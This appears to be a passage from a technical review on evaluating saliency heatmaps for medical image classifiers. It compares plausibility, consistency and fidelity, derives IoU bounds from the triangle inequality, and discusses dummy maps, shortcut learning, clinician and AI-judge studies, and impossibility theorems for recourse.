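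CheXlocalize is still used, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tests multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, on nine of its ten findings. Heatmaps still trail radiologists. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 520 of the benchmark's findings. The hit rate was 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. These networks were trained on another hospital's X-rays and used singly rather than in groups of 30, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2022.

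### Centred objects and partial objects

A heatmap can score well simply because the thing it should mark is always in the same place. An enlarged heart is an example, since hearts don't move around much from one chest X-ray to the next. Qiu tested for this as follows:

1. Turn the heatmap into a box.
2. Make control boxes of exactly the same size, but shift one, put one in a random place and put one in the centre of the image.
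3. Count how often each box overlaps the radiologist's box by a set amount.
4. Compare the heatmap's box with whichever control did best for that finding.

When Qiu required only a tenth of the box to overlap the radiologist's box, a control for plain CAM succeeded on every enlarged heart. Of the other seven findings in ChestX-ray14, CAM reliably beat its controls on two. Grad-CAM beat them on three or four, depending on the measure of overlap. These counts may be slightly low, because choosing the best control after seeing the results makes the test stricter.

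It is possible to pass the test. When Qiu applied it to the radiologists in CheXlocalize, they beat their controls on between four and seven of the seven or eight findings where the controls left room to do better. The counts depend on which group Qiu used as the reference and how the outlines were converted to boxes. CAM and Grad-CAM beat their controls on two or three.

Ordinary photographs have the same problem. Ayyar and colleagues note that images in standard classification datasets usually show one object near the centre, so even a dummy map that marks only the centre can look plausible.

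Comparing maps with object masks also penalises maps that are correct but incomplete. A classifier needs only enough of an object to tell it apart from the other classes. If the wings are enough to identify an aeroplane, a faithful map may mark the wings and leave out the fuselage. If the wings make up half the object mask, a map that marks them exactly has an IoU of 0.5, while a map that marks the whole aeroplane, including parts the network ignored, has an IoU of 1.

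In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad found that Grad-CAM covered only 50–60% of the object on average in Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday objects. They measured coverage against masks from a segmentation program, SAM2, rather than human outlines. They also report an average IoU of 0.70 for Grad-CAM on the same dataset. IoU can't exceed coverage when both use the same mask and cut-off, so the two figures must come from different masks or settings, and the 50–60% is best treated as a rough estimate.

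The hit rate doesn't penalise incomplete maps because it only requires the hottest pixel to be inside the outline. But it ignores the rest of the map, and when objects are centred, a map that just highlights the middle of the image can score well.

### Plausibility without fidelity

Suppose a hospital prints patient information in the corner of its X-rays, and a classifier learns to predict pneumonia when that text indicates intensive care. A faithful heatmap would mark the printed text, so its IoU with a radiologist's outline of the infected lung would be zero. A heatmap that marked the infected lung instead would get a high score but mislead readers, because the classifier didn't use the lung to make its prediction.

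A low plausibility score can therefore mean that the map is wrong, or that the map is right and the model is relying on something it shouldn't. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which explained the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists. Somani and Prasad describe similar shortcuts in other classifiers. Maps of a bird classifier mark the perch or the foliage instead of the bird, and in medical work they cite, maps highlighted ruler marks.

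Qiu shows that a heatmap can be plausible even if it is made without the classifier. A separate network, trained without diagnoses, compared each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays and marked whatever looked unusual. At a required IoU of 0.1, boxes from these maps were correct for 50.4% of findings, averaged over the eight types, compared with 48.4% for plain CAM and 53.3% for Grad-CAM, which both use the classifier.

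Multiplying the unusualness map by a map from the classifier raised the figure to 59.8%. But the combined map was less faithful than either CAM or Grad-CAM when Qiu covered parts of the image and measured how the classifier's score changed. Qiu developed and scored the combination on the same boxes, so the improvement in overlap may be overstated. Even so, the example shows that adding information the classifier never used can make its explanation less faithful even as it becomes more plausible.

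Someone using the model may care less about its reasoning than about whether its answer is right. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether plausible heatmaps tend to accompany correct answers, using X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data and from hospitals elsewhere in the United States and in Vietnam. New patients' X-rays don't come with a radiologist's outline, so the researchers used a measure that needs only general anatomy:

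enrichment = (share of the map's total score inside the chest region) / (share of the image occupied by that region)

If the chest region fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's score, the enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the whole image gets 1.

Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models reported were false alarms, depending on the model and hospital. Enrichment did little to identify them. In random pairs of one correct and one false report from the training hospital, the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map had higher enrichment for the correct report only 48% of the time, while the model's confidence was higher for the correct report 65% of the time. At the Vietnamese hospitals, the figures were 62% for enrichment and 69% for confidence.

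Chapagai and colleagues then added enrichment to an error detector based on the model's confidence, which they had tuned at the training hospital. The addition made the detector worse for the convolutional network at the Vietnamese hospitals. After accounting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Vietnam. Across all the hospitals and both models, the researchers could rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point on the same pairwise measure.

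They explain that a confident false alarm arises when the network finds strong evidence for a disease, and that this evidence is usually somewhere in the chest, just as it is for a correct report. The measure can't distinguish a map that marks the lesion from one that marks healthy lung, so a stricter kind of plausibility might identify more errors if someone could measure it without an outline.

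### What an explanation does to its reader

Heatmaps might still help if people could use them to notice when a model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients' symptoms, examination results and chest X-rays, and asked them to diagnose the cause of each patient's acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

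Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without AI, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
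|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With heatmaps, clinicians regained only about 2 of the 11 points they lost because of the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial does not establish whether heatmaps help moderately, slightly or not at all.

One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia, and its heatmaps marked signs of age such as low bone density. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient without pneumonia whose heatmap clearly marked bones outside the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. The map was faithful but visibly implausible, which should have warned them, but it didn't do so reliably. Jabbour suggests that clinicians have trouble understanding such explanations.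 However, the survey used written cases, and clinicians might check a model's advice more carefully with a real patient.

The trial did not isolate the opposite danger, a convincing explanation accompanying a wrong answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, but they used written explanations and AI readers, so their results may not carry over to people looking at heatmaps.

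Researchers gave 14 multimodal AI models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked each model to judge whether the answer was correct. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. This fell to 29.7% with an ordinary written justification and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as the ordinary justifications. The models accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" after seeing a plausible explanation.

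The explanations seem to have made the judges more lenient rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With an ordinary justification, wrongful rejections of correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%, and overall accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points. Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss most of the effect. Generic text that didn't support the answer made the judges slightly stricter, so the presence of an explanation was not enough to make them more lenient. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more of the wrong answers when they came with a plausible explanation.

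## Why one map can pass both checks

The definitions allow a heatmap to be steady and also mark what an expert would mark. If a map agrees closely with the expert on both the original image and the altered copy, it can change only a little between them. When both checks use IoU, we can calculate exactly how much it can change.

### How each score limits the other

Let the distance between two regions be 1 minus their IoU, so identical regions are 0 apart and regions that share no pixels are 1 apart. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one region to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (Bădică and Bădică, 2026) credits Levandowsky and Winter with an early proof in 1971, and *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) lists several others.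 The easiest proof to follow relies on shuffling the pixels.

If the pixels of the image are put in random order, the first pixel in region A is also the first pixel in region B exactly when the first pixel from their combined area lies in both regions. The probability of that is the IoU, so the distance between A and B is the probability that their first pixels differ. When they differ, the first pixel of a third region C can match at most one of them. The distance from A to B therefore can't exceed the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B.

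Now let M be the hot region of the map for an image, and M′ the hot region for a slightly altered copy. R and R′ are the reference annotations of the two images. Going from M to M′ by way of the annotations gives

d(M, M′) ≤ d(M, R) + d(R, R′) + d(R′, M′)

Making an X-ray grainier doesn't move the lesion, so R and R′ are the same and the middle term is zero. In terms of IoU, this becomes

consistency ≥ plausibility on the original + plausibility on the copy − 1

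If plausibility is 0.9 on both images, consistency can be as low as 0.8 but no lower. If plausibility is 0.5 on both, consistency can be as low as 0. For example, if one map marks all of a lesion except its leftmost tenth and the other marks all except its rightmost tenth, each has a plausibility of 0.9 and their IoU with each other is 0.8. If one map marks only the left half and the other only the right half, each has a plausibility of 0.5 and their IoU is 0.

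Real heatmaps rarely have a plausibility near 0.9. In Qiu's comparison of two groups of radiologists, a typical pair of outlines could not have an IoU above 0.68. A plausibility of 0.68 on both images would guarantee a consistency of only 0.36, so in practice an evaluator still has to measure consistency separately. The guarantee also weakens if a different radiologist outlines the copy. If the two outlines have an IoU of 0.68, a plausibility of 0.9 on both images guarantees a consistency of only 0.48.

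The inequality also holds going from M′ to the annotation by way of M, so with a consistency of 0.95, plausibility can change by at most 0.05 in either direction. A map that scores 0.10 on the original can't score above 0.15 on the copy, so a consistent map that marks the wrong place on the original will also mark the wrong place on the copy. This limit applies only when the evaluator compares each altered image with the original. If the X-ray dose falls in ten steps and each map has an IoU of 0.95 with the one before, plausibility could change by as much as 0.5 in total.

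The same argument applies to rotations once the evaluator rotates the second map and its annotation back, so that the annotation lines up with the original. Rotating a map and its annotation by the same angle doesn't change how much they overlap, apart from small errors at pixel edges and any corners that leave the frame. *Evaluating Explainability* includes a mammogram that was rotated by 50 degrees and then returned, with its heatmap, to its original position.

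### The limits under other measures

These limits hold only if both checks compare the same hot regions. The FDA researchers use IoU for both criteria, but they also measure consistency with SSIM and mean squared error. The derivation doesn't cover a mixture of measures.

An evaluator can avoid choosing a cut-off by using a version of IoU that works on the scores themselves, provided none are negative. It adds up the smaller of the two scores at each pixel and divides by the sum of the larger ones. Kosub shows that 1 minus this ratio also satisfies the triangle inequality. So does 1 minus the similarity measure often used with gaze maps, because it equals half the total absolute difference between the two maps.

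Correlation gives a weaker guarantee than IoU. Two maps can each have a correlation of 0.87 with a gaze map but only about 0.5 with each other. If those 0.87 scores were IoUs, the two maps would have an IoU of at least 0.74 with each other. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (Van Dongen and Enright, 2012) explains that 1 minus the correlation breaks the triangle inequality, but the angle whose cosine equals the correlation obeys it. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees. Two maps that are each this far from the gaze map can be 51.7 degrees apart, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.62. The table compares the limits, assuming that the annotation doesn't change.

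| Known scores | Limit with IoU | Limit with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of 0.9 on both images | Consistency at least 0.80 | Consistency at least 0.62 |
| Plausibility of 0.5 on both images | Consistency at least 0 | Consistency at least −0.50 |
| Consistency of 0.95, plausibility of 0.5 on the original | Plausibility on the copy between 0.45 and 0.55 | Plausibility on the copy between 0.20 and 0.75 |

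The last row matters most in practice. Two maps with a correlation of 0.95 may look almost the same, but one can agree with human viewers much better than the other.

### The four combinations

Suppose a lesion fills a 20 × 20 pixel square and stays in the same place in the altered copy of the image. A heatmap can then be consistent, plausible, both or neither.

| Combination | Hot region on the original | Hot region on the copy | Plausibility | Consistency |
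|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and plausible | A 20 × 20 square, 1 pixel too far left | The same square, 1 pixel too far right | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Consistent but implausible | A 20 × 20 square on a label in the corner | The same square, 1 pixel further right | 0 and 0 | 0.90 |
| Plausible but inconsistent | The left half of the lesion | The right half of the lesion | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |
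| Neither | A label in the corner | Healthy tissue on the other side | 0 and 0 | 0 |

A map that is consistent but implausible may still describe the model accurately. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes a detector trained on photographs in which every stop sign had a yellow circle at the top right corner of its bounding box. The average saliency map for stop signs had a hot spot in that corner. If the detector still relies on the circle when the image gets a little noisier, a faithful map should still mark it. The average map doesn't test this kind of consistency, because it combines maps of different photographs.

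Maps can be plausible but inconsistent only if the standard of plausibility is fairly lenient. If two maps share no pixels, their IoUs with the same outline can't add up to more than 1, so they can't both score above 0.5. The hit rate is more lenient, since the hottest pixel can move from a bird's beak to its tail and still count as a hit both times.

It also matters whether the evaluator scores plausibility on the altered copy. A perfect score on the original alone doesn't show whether the method is consistent, because the hot region on the copy could be anywhere. Someone who finds a method plausible but inconsistent should check whether its maps of the altered images were plausible too. If they were not, the method loses its plausibility when the image changes, which is a more serious fault than highlighting a different part of the lesion.

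### How little it takes to pass both

A map can do well on both checks without using the model or the image's content. Xu-Darme and colleagues made a dummy map called CB-CAM (centre-biased CAM) by taking a 7 × 7 grid with a 1 in the middle and 0 everywhere else, then stretching it to the size of the image. This produces the same central blob for every image, so CB-CAM scores a perfect 0 on the Lipschitz measure.

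On 50 images from SALICON, CB-CAM had an average correlation of 0.35 with the record of where people looked, compared with 0.28 for Grad-CAM. Only two of the seven real methods did better. The lead over Grad-CAM may not be reliable, because the scores varied widely between images. On the similarity measure, CB-CAM scored 0.33, below all seven real methods, probably because the blob is much smaller than the area people look at. Even so, a map that contains no information about the image or the model should not beat most real methods on any measure of plausibility.

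One map can pass both checks because people tend to look at the centre of an image. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) gives several possible reasons for this, including viewing habits and where the eyes start, and reports that a synthetic centre map covers most of the places where people look. Photographers also tend to put the main object in the middle. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that pointing at the centre of every image gives "surprisingly high accuracy" on the hit rate.

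Abnormalities in medical images also have typical positions. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) averaged all the boxes that marked pneumonia in its training and validation X-rays, and used the result as a fixed map for every new patient. Maps were scored by how well the value of each pixel predicted whether it lay inside the reference box, with 1 as a perfect score. The fixed map scored 0.465, higher than seven of the eight saliency methods tested. The exception was XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over whole regions of the image and scored 0.519. For collapsed lungs, a similar average outline scored significantly higher than four methods and lower only than XRAI. Since a fixed map never changes, it would also be perfectly consistent under noise or a lower X-ray dose.

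Fixed maps are fairly easy to detect by shifting the image. If the evaluator shifts the image 40 pixels to the right and then shifts the second map back, CB-CAM's central blob ends up 40 pixels too far left. Rotating the image about its centre may not expose CB-CAM, because the blob is roughly round and looks much the same after the evaluator rotates it back.

A map that depends on the image but not on the classifier is harder to detect. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) used one as a control in a study of mammograms. The map is made by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the X-ray from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that are brighter than their surroundings. If the image shifts, the spots shift with it, and the light blur should remove much of the fine grain that a lower dose adds. Where a lesion is easy to see, such a map could be both consistent and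 plausible. Qiu's maps of unusual-looking patches also did not depend on the classifier, and they located disease about as well as plain CAM. Changing the image will not reliably expose maps like these, so the evaluator has to change the model and check whether the map changes too.

### When the map has to follow the model

XRAI, the best of the real methods in Arun and colleagues' study, failed the weight-randomisation test on both datasets. To pass, its maps from before and after randomisation had to be less alike than its maps for two different X-rays typically were. XRAI also had the maps that agreed best between separately trained networks, which would look like a strength without the randomisation test.

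Despite the failure, XRAI's maps depend at least partly on the model, since they located pneumonia significantly better with trained weights than with random ones. SmoothGrad's maps, by contrast, located pneumonia better with random weights, so training did not make them more plausible.

Whether one map can pass both checks is therefore an interesting question only for maps that also depend on the model. Suppose we knew the region U that the model used, and measured fidelity as the IoU between U and the hot region of the map. The triangle inequality then gives

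overlap of U with the annotation ≥ fidelity + plausibility − 1

If a map has a fidelity of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.9, the region the model used must have an IoU of at least 0.8 with the expert's outline. If consistency is also 0.9, and fidelity is 0.9 on the altered image too, the regions the model used on the two images must have an IoU of at least 0.7 with each other. A faithful map that passes both checks is therefore evidence that the model keeps using roughly the region an expert would mark. If the model relies on printed text in the corner instead, a map with a fidelity of 0.9 can't have a plausibility above 0.1. A map can also be plausible without showing what the model used. If fidelity is 0 and plausibility is 0.9, the region the model used can have an IoU of at most 0.1 with the outline. If fidelity is unknown, high scores on the other two checks don't limit which region the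 model could have used.

An evaluator can test whether the model relies on the annotated region, even though nobody can normally see U. Jaheen used the surrounding tissue to fill in each lesion and a narrow margin around it, then recorded how far the classifier's cancer score fell. From this, Jaheen subtracted the average fall after filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. A positive result means the classifier relied on the lesion more than on other tissue.

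The classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts than in other breasts. Grad-CAM's hottest point also fell on or near the lesion less often in dense breasts, in 44% of cases compared with 58%. About half of that difference arose because the two groups had different kinds of lesions and images. But with random weights, Grad-CAM marked lesions at least as strongly in dense breasts as in others, so some of its lower plausibility in dense breasts probably reflected what the classifiers had learned.

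## Four situations in which the criteria pull apart

When a heatmap does well on one criterion and badly on the other, the cause may be the altered image, the width of the heatmap or the model it explains. The explanation method is only sometimes the cause, so an evaluator needs a way to tell these causes apart.

### The altered image changes the annotation

High plausibility guarantees some consistency only if an expert would mark the same place on both images. Suppose a radiologist outlines a lesion as a 20 × 20 pixel square on a normal-dose mammogram. At a much lower X-ray dose, grain hides the lesion's faint edges, so the radiologist outlines only its dense 9 × 9 core. The two outlines have an IoU of 81/400, or about 0.2. A map that matches the radiologist's outline exactly on both images therefore has perfect plausibility but a consistency of about 0.2.

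For less than perfect maps, the triangle inequality gives

consistency ≤ IoU of the two annotations + (1 − plausibility on the original) + (1 − plausibility on the copy)

If the annotations have an IoU of 0.2 and plausibility is 0.9 on both images, consistency can be at most 0.4. In the mammogram example, a plausibility of 0.9 requires a hot region of at least 360 pixels on the original and at most 90 on the copy, so the IoU of the two regions can't exceed 0.25. These limits apply to every method, whether or not its maps are faithful to the model.

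The natural reply is that the dose fell too far, because a consistency test is meant for changes that shouldn't matter, and hiding most of a lesion does matter. To check whether a change is small enough, an evaluator can ask radiologists to outline the lesion in both images without telling them that the images are paired. The change is small enough if the outlines at the two doses agree about as well as the same radiologists' repeated outlines of one image. An IoU of 0.2 would almost certainly be too low.

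In *Evaluating Explainability*, the model's accuracy stayed stable as the dose fell, but that doesn't show that a radiologist would still see the lesion. The simulation also fixes the lesion's position, so the reference is the same at every dose. If noise hid the lesion, a map that marked it would keep its full plausibility score, even though a radiologist would see no reason for the mark.

The reply works less well for lesions that are barely visible. Suppose 55% of radiologists mark a lesion at the normal dose and 45% at a slightly lower one. If the reference is a majority vote, the outline vanishes at the lower dose and the two annotations do not overlap, although opinion has hardly shifted. An evaluator can avoid this by recording the share of radiologists who mark each pixel. The version of IoU for scores then gives 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, and most of the conflict disappears.

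### Wide maps are steadier and less precise

Now suppose the annotation stays fixed but the map moves. A lesion fills 10 × 10 pixels, and noise shifts the hot region 5 pixels to the right. If the hot region is also 10 × 10 and starts exactly on the lesion, the original and shifted regions share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so consistency is 0.33. If the hot region is 20 × 20 and starts centred on the lesion, they share 300 pixels and cover 500, so consistency rises to 0.60. In general, a square region w pixels wide has a consistency of (w − 5)/(w + 5). The table shows how plausibility changes as the region grows.

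| Side of the hot region | Consistency | Plausibility on the original | Plausibility on the copy | Mean plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 14 pixels | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 20 pixels | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 pixels | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

All four regions moved by the same 5 pixels. The wide ones score better on consistency only because 5 pixels is a smaller fraction of their width. The calculation doesn't use the model, so the conflict arises even if we disregard fidelity.

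Widening the map lowers plausibility only when the map is already about as large as the annotation. If the lesion were 20 × 20, the 20 × 20 region would have a mean plausibility of 0.80 and the 10 × 10 region 0.25, so the wider region would score higher on both checks. The conflict therefore arises mostly with small findings, where Saporta and colleagues also found Grad-CAM weakest.

Class activation maps are the usual example of wide maps. If the hot region is a single 32 × 32 pixel cell of ResNet-50's final grid, a small disturbance doesn't move it unless another cell becomes the hottest. But its IoU with a 10 × 10 lesion can't exceed 100/1,024, or about 0.10. A higher cut-off on the stretched map can shrink the region, though the grid still limits how well the map can place it. The FDA researchers similarly suggest that Eigen-CAM was less plausible than Ablation-CAM because it captures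 broad patterns of activation, which may not pick out a small lesion.

The choice of measure can hide the effect of width. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) compares maps of the same test images from two ResNet-50 networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 photographs. The average SSIM was 0.872 for Grad-CAM maps and 0.163 for plain gradients. When only the 500 highest-scoring pixels were compared, the average IoU was 0.110 for Grad-CAM and 0.061 for plain gradients. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to Grad-CAM's concentrated, block-like patterns. They compared maps from two networks rather than maps of an image and its altered copy, but the two measures would probably diverge in the same way there.

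To check whether a method seems consistent only because it highlights large regions, an evaluator can keep the same number of pixels from every map, for instance as many as the annotation contains. If the 20 × 20 region has its highest values in the middle, its top 100 pixels form a 10 × 10 square that also moves by 5 pixels, and the method loses its advantage in consistency. It also helps to know the IoU expected by chance, which is roughly q/(2 − q) for two random selections of pixels that each cover a share q of the image. That is 0.33 for maps that cover half the image and 0.005 for maps that cover 1% of it.

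Averaging, as in SmoothGrad, can also widen a map, but doesn't always. Suppose three noisy copies of an image give 10 × 10 hot regions, one exactly on the lesion, one 5 pixels too far left and one 5 pixels too far right. Their mean IoU with the lesion is 0.56. The average of the three maps is a strip 20 pixels wide and 10 high, and its middle half scores twice as much as its ends. If the evaluator keeps every pixel with at least half the maximum score, the hot region is the whole strip and its IoU is 0.50. A slightly higher cut-off leaves only the middle half, which matches the lesion exactly. So averaging can improve both consistency and plausibility when the displacements are random and centred on the right place.

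### The model steadily relies on the wrong thing

The remaining conflicts appear only if the map must also be faithful. The simplest case is the classifier that relies on printed text in the corner of an X-ray. Its faithful maps are consistent but implausible.

Classifiers often rely on a shortcut only partly, which is harder to notice. For example, a skin-cancer classifier might use 100 pixels of a mole and 100 pixels of a ruler lying next to it. A faithful map would mark both, so its plausibility would be 0.5. A map that left out the ruler would have a plausibility of 1 but a fidelity of only 0.5. If both maps are perfectly consistent, an evaluator who compares the methods only on consistency and plausibility will choose the one that leaves out the ruler.

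Before blaming the model, the evaluator has to rule out that the map is wrong. One way is to erase the ruler, fill the gap with skin and see whether the score falls, then paste the ruler into photographs that never had one and see whether the score rises. Pasting anything into a photograph can change the score, so the evaluator should also test a blank strip of the same size, pasted in the same place, as a control. If the score changes with the ruler but hardly at all with the strip, the classifier relies on the ruler and the map correctly marked it. If the score changes with neither, the low plausibility comes from the explanation method.

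Sometimes the annotation is at fault instead. Ye and Farnia mention earlier research that used saliency maps to find which parts of a retinal photograph are related to anaemia. When the aim is discovery, agreement with what experts already look for is a poor standard, because a real discovery would score badly. Testing the classifier on data from another hospital can help separate the two cases, because a genuine sign of disease should still predict the disease there, while a printed label or a ruler probably won't.

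### The model itself is unstable

A faithful map also has to change if the model uses different parts of two nearly identical images. Suppose a mammogram contains two lesions of 100 pixels each, and a radiologist outlines both. The classifier uses only the left lesion when the image is fairly smooth and only the right one when it is slightly grainier. A faithful map marks the left lesion on the smooth original and the right one on a slightly grainier copy, so its plausibility is 0.5 on each image and its consistency is 0. A map that marks both lesions on both images scores 1 on both criteria, but half the pixels it marks on each image did not influence the output.

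Other kinds of model can also produce a map that jumps between two regions. For example, a second classifier's score might be the larger of two numbers, one for the evidence in each lesion. On the original image, the left lesion provides 5.0 and the right 4.9, and a little noise reverses their order. The gradient map then jumps from one lesion to the other, as it does for the switching classifier, but hiding the lesions distinguishes the two classifiers.

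| Classifier and image | Nothing hidden | Left lesion hidden | Right lesion hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, original | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Switching, copy | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger value, original | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Larger value, copy | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0 |

For the classifier that takes the larger value, either lesion alone is enough to report cancer in both images. A map that marks both lesions describes this fairly well, and it conflicts with fidelity only if fidelity means matching the gradient. The classifier is also sound, since each lesion is a good reason to report cancer. For the switching classifier, a map that stays the same across the two images is wrong by either standard, because hiding the unused lesion does not change the output.

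A map that stays the same can be more misleading when the classifier switches between a relevant region and an irrelevant one. If added noise makes the classifier rely on a label in the corner instead of the lesion, a faithful map highlights the label and fails the consistency check. A map that still highlights the lesion passes, but hides that the classifier has stopped using the lesion.

Some measures still require explanations to be steady even where the model's output changes quickly. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose four axioms for reliable explanations in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, one of which limits how fast the explanation may change with the input, regardless of how fast the model's output changes. In their synthetic test, a constant explanation scored a perfect 1 on every axis of reliability they list. The gradient multiplied by the input scored about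 0.21 for steadiness over time, although they describe it as highly useful for prediction. They acknowledge that the constant explanation provides no actionable information, and they intend their index to complement tests of faithfulness.

However, an unstable output doesn't always force the picture to change visibly. If the output jumps by 5, the scores in an Integrated Gradients map have to rise by 5 in total, but a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so raising each pixel's score by 0.0001 would be enough. The picture has to change visibly when the model shifts to using different regions.

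Some evidence suggests that changing the model eases the conflict. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) compares explanations of two networks that classify handwritten digits, an ordinary one and one trained on adversarial examples. Every explanation method was less sensitive to changes in the image and more faithful when applied to the adversarially trained network.

### What steadiness costs in fidelity

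Someone who can't change the model can still choose explanation maps that vary less between similar inputs than the model does. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) optimises explanations directly for properties such as faithfulness and robustness, and argues that the right balance depends on the task. Because robustness compares explanations of different inputs, the method has to choose the explanation of an input together with those of its neighbours.

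A simple version with two images shows how the exchange works. Let g and g′ be the gradient maps of an image and its altered copy, and choose new maps s and s′ that make the following as small as possible:

‖s − g‖² + ‖s′ − g′‖² + λ‖s − s′‖²

The first two terms penalise departures from the gradients, and the third penalises differences between the maps, with λ setting its weight. At the minimum,

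s − s′ = (g − g′)/(1 + 2λ)

and the average of the two maps stays the same. In the earlier two-pixel model, whose score is ten times the brighter pixel, g is (10, 0) and g′ is (0, 10). With λ = 0 the maps remain at these values. With λ = 1 they become (6.7, 3.3) and (3.3, 6.7), and as λ grows both approach (5, 5). The distance of each map from its gradient rises from 0 to 4.7 and then towards 7.1. If g and g′ had been equal, the third term would have cost nothing. Under this definition, steadiness and fidelity conflict only where the model's own sensitivities differ between the images.

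Ye and Farnia analyse the same trade-off for SmoothGrad. As the added noise grows, their upper bound on how much a map depends on the training data falls, while their upper bound on the distance between the smoothed and original maps rises in proportion to the noise. These bounds don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, since the true distance could be far below its bound. Their experiments are better evidence, because on two collections of photographs, more noise consistently made the maps of separately trained networks more alike and moved them further from the unsmoothed maps.

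Ye and Farnia define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map, so any smoothing that changes the map counts as a loss. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* instead measures how badly a map predicts the change in the model's output when the image changes. As the smoothing radius rose from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits, the maps became steadily less sensitive, while the prediction error fell at first and then rose, so moderate smoothing improved both.

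The two-pixel model suggests why. At (0.50, 0.49), the gradient map is (10, 0) and the smoothed map is about (5.3, 4.7). Raising or lowering either pixel by 0.1 gives four altered images. The gradient predicts two of the four score changes exactly and is wrong by 0.9 on the other two, for a total squared error of 1.62. The smoothed map is wrong by between 0.4 and 0.5 on all four, for a total of 0.81. For changes too small to alter which pixel is brighter, only the gradient is exact. Which map is more faithful therefore depends on how far from the original image the evaluator tests them.

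Another drawback of smooth class activation maps is that they can misrepresent the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) point out that networks with ReLU activations sometimes rely on individual pixels. They argue that Grad-CAM and similar methods get smooth maps by explaining a surrogate of the network, and call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap".

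*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of explanation properties, reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. It says that reducing sensitivity can reduce faithfulness, but it also cites a proof that smoothing increases faithfulness under some assumptions.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

No theorem could show that consistency and plausibility always conflict. If the annotation is the same on both images, a map that copies it scores perfectly on both checks. This is true even if the classifier is biased or unstable, so those conflicts arise only when the evaluator also requires fidelity. An impossibility result for a fixed annotation therefore needs some further requirement. If altering the image changes the annotation, even a map that copies the annotation cannot pass both checks.

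The best-known result of this kind concerns recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call a method continuous if its scores never jump, and recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a change that would give the person the result they want whenever such a change is within reach. They prove that, for essentially any way of defining the desired result in terms of the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

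Their proof idea is easiest to follow with one feature x and a model that outputs x²:

1. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2 in either direction.
2. If x is below −0.75, only moving left works, so the score has to be negative. If x is above 0.75, only moving right works, so it has to be positive.
3. Between these points both directions work. The score may have either sign there, but it can't be zero, because zero doesn't point anywhere.
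4. A continuous score can't get from negative to positive without passing through zero, so a recourse-sensitive score has to jump.

Fokkema and colleagues also give an example with images. A website accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness, which the program measures by squaring the difference. If the two are equally bright, lightening or darkening the background would help, but the gradient is zero, so the heatmap is blank. For one of their rejected portraits, the gradient methods produced a blank heatmap even though a darker background could have changed the decision.

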